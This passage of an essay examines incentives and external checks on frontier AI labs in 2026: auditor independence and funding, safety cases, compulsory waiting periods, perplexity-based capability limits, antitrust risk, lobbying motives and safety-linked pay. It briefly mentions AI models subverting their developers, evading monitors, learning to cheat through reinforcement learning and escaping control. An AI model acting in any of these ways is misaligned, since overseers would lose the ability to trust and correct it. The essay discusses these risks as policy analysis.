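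Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR is small, some of its staff have close friends at the labs, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Even examiners with legal powers can fail, though. The Federal Reserve's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors had noticed problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the labs' decisions.

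### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI chose it and must approve the staff it sends.

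A large experiment in India supports Anthropic's view. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat that normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had a second team check some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The result suggests that changing who pays the auditor can affect how a company behaves, though it may not carry over fully to AI, because measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether a model would deceive its developers.

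The current American plan lets the companies choose their own auditors. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, under the voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month after that deadline, so the companies may pick their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

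A lab can also choose which tests to skip. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute days before Amodei called for outsiders to examine every frontier lab.

### Safety cases

OpenAI has also tried to change the incentives inside the company by proposing safety cases during its September pause. Apollo's assignment suggests that a lab would have to show that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests don't provoke it to try, that it hasn't tried during internal use, and that monitors could detect it planning to.

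A safety case requires the people who want to go ahead with a model to show that it is safe enough, whereas in an ordinary launch a worried researcher has to persuade colleagues that it is dangerous. A team that neglects its evidence therefore delays its own launch. OpenAI now requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before release. The earlier review is useful because several of the 2026 incidents involved models that were never released to the public.

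The weakness of a safety case is that the company both writes and judges it. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) investigated the loss of a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people who wrote it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the document as paperwork. A lab with a launch date and a model that has behaved well so far could easily do the same.

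### A waiting period for every lab

A lab's internal rules can't stop a rival from launching first. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could make AI's risks more acute, and he called for slower progress. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs and a government power to block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

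Suppose, as before, that a new model makes research 50% faster. A lab that waits 75 days to use it gives up about 37 days of extra progress. If it waits alone, its rivals gain those 37 days. If every lab must wait, none gains on the others, and each can test its model for 75 days without slowing its research any further. But the wait would do little to discourage an early public release, and might encourage one, since a model that can't yet help with research can still earn money.

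Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, which would set it back about a week in this example. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that, alongside the delay, the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to projects such as alignment.

Shareholders did not seem to mind. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news, which would have added roughly $1.8 billion to each founder's holding. The rise may have had other causes, or investors may have thought that a short delay would cost little or that new laws would hurt rivals more. But if investors regularly rewarded caution, equity would give people much less reason to rush.

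### Perplexity as a limit

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The yardstick they suggested, which came from Pachocki, is perplexity. To measure it, researchers run a model on a text and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

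perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three tokens, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so the agreement would set a perplexity level that no lab could go below without stronger safeguards.

Labs would then look for ways to improve their models without lowering perplexity. In his reply for Anthropic, Jared Kaplan objected that the limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. A lab could stop pretraining just above the limit and use reinforcement learning to make the model far more capable, so the limit might encourage the kind of training that can teach a model to cheat.

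A lab that wanted its model to look less capable could also leave material similar to the test text out of its training data. Companies split text into tokens differently, so they would have to convert their perplexity figures to a common unit before comparing them. Labs could fix some of these faults by combining perplexity with other tests, but they would have to agree on the tests, and each would know which ones favoured its own models.

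### The antitrust problem

Rival labs that agree to slow down may also be breaking the law. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

American courts are strict with competitors who agree to restrict competition, even for good reasons. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe work. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, so an executive who signs an agreement with rivals to slow down exposes the company to a legal risk that it would avoid by continuing to compete.

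The subscribers may still lose their case, because leaders who separately praise a slowdown have not necessarily agreed to anything, and companies are allowed to lobby together for a law. Shared safety standards are also easier to defend than a joint decision to stop training. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce consulted antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed clearer guidance. A law that made every lab wait would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing among themselves.

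### Sincere, strategic or both?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that companies bend regulation to serve their own interests. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic.

Large companies can often afford to comply with rules that would ruin small ones. If audits and reports cost $20 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Amodei's proposals apply to frontier labs, so most start-ups would be exempt. The rules could still protect the leaders by making it harder for a new company to catch up.

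Speeches calling for rules that bind everyone are very weak evidence of a lab leader's motives. A leader may call for such rules because they sincerely think stopping alone would achieve nothing, or because they expect the rules to hurt rivals more. The same person can have both motives, particularly if they believe the world is safer when their own company leads.

A leader's support for a rule would be more informative if the rule hurt their own company most. A long compulsory wait might do that to Anthropic, which needs fast growth to pay for its computing power, whereas Google can fall back on advertising. This counts somewhat in Amodei's favour. Private lobbying is also informative. Curi reports that officials in Washington are frustrated with AI companies that oppose regulation at some times and support it at others. A company can honestly change its mind, but one that praises a principle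 and then works to weaken each bill containing it is probably not being honest.

Voluntary sacrifices are harder to interpret. Anthropic's 14-day wait could mean that it wants credit for caution without the sacrifice, or that it sincerely fears what a less careful rival would do with a two-month lead. A better test would be for the labs to agree on limits and penalties before anyone knows which lab will be ahead when the rules apply. A lab that supported a strict rule only while it was ahead would have trouble accepting those terms.

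### Paying people for safety

A company could also change the incentives directly by tying part of people's pay to safety. Since 2024, Microsoft has similarly tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on cybersecurity, a change it made after serious breaches.

Bonuses could offset what some employees lose when a release is delayed, but they are least useful for the people with the most power over the release. If a six-month delay cut the share price by 5%, the researcher with $5 million in equity would lose $250,000, which a $500,000 bonus would more than cover. The same bonus would not cover the $2.2 million that the average Anthropic employee would lose, and it would be negligible to a founder who stood to lose $1 billion.

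Paying staff to meet safety targets can also lead them to improve the measure instead of safety. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had taken falling injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe. Those rates mostly reflected everyday accidents and were a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. An AI lab that paid people for reducing harmful chatbot answers could similarly take a drop in those answers as a sign that a model would not escape its control.

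If a bonus depends on having no incidents, staff may stop reporting them. For example, if an engineer would lose a $100,000 bonus by reporting a suspicious training run, and the company would have a 20% chance of discovering a concealed incident, hiding it would cost the engineer $20,000 on average. The company would need to add a penalty of more than $400,000 for concealment to make reporting cost the engineer less than hiding.

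Few employees could pay that in cash, but a lab could hold back some of their shares for several years and cancel them if it found that they had hidden a danger. British regulators introduced a comparable rule in 2015, which lets banks reclaim bonuses for at least seven years. OpenAI's old exit agreements show how a lab might misuse such a power. Somebody outside the company would therefore have to decide what counted as concealment, or managers could threaten the shares of people who had reported a problem.
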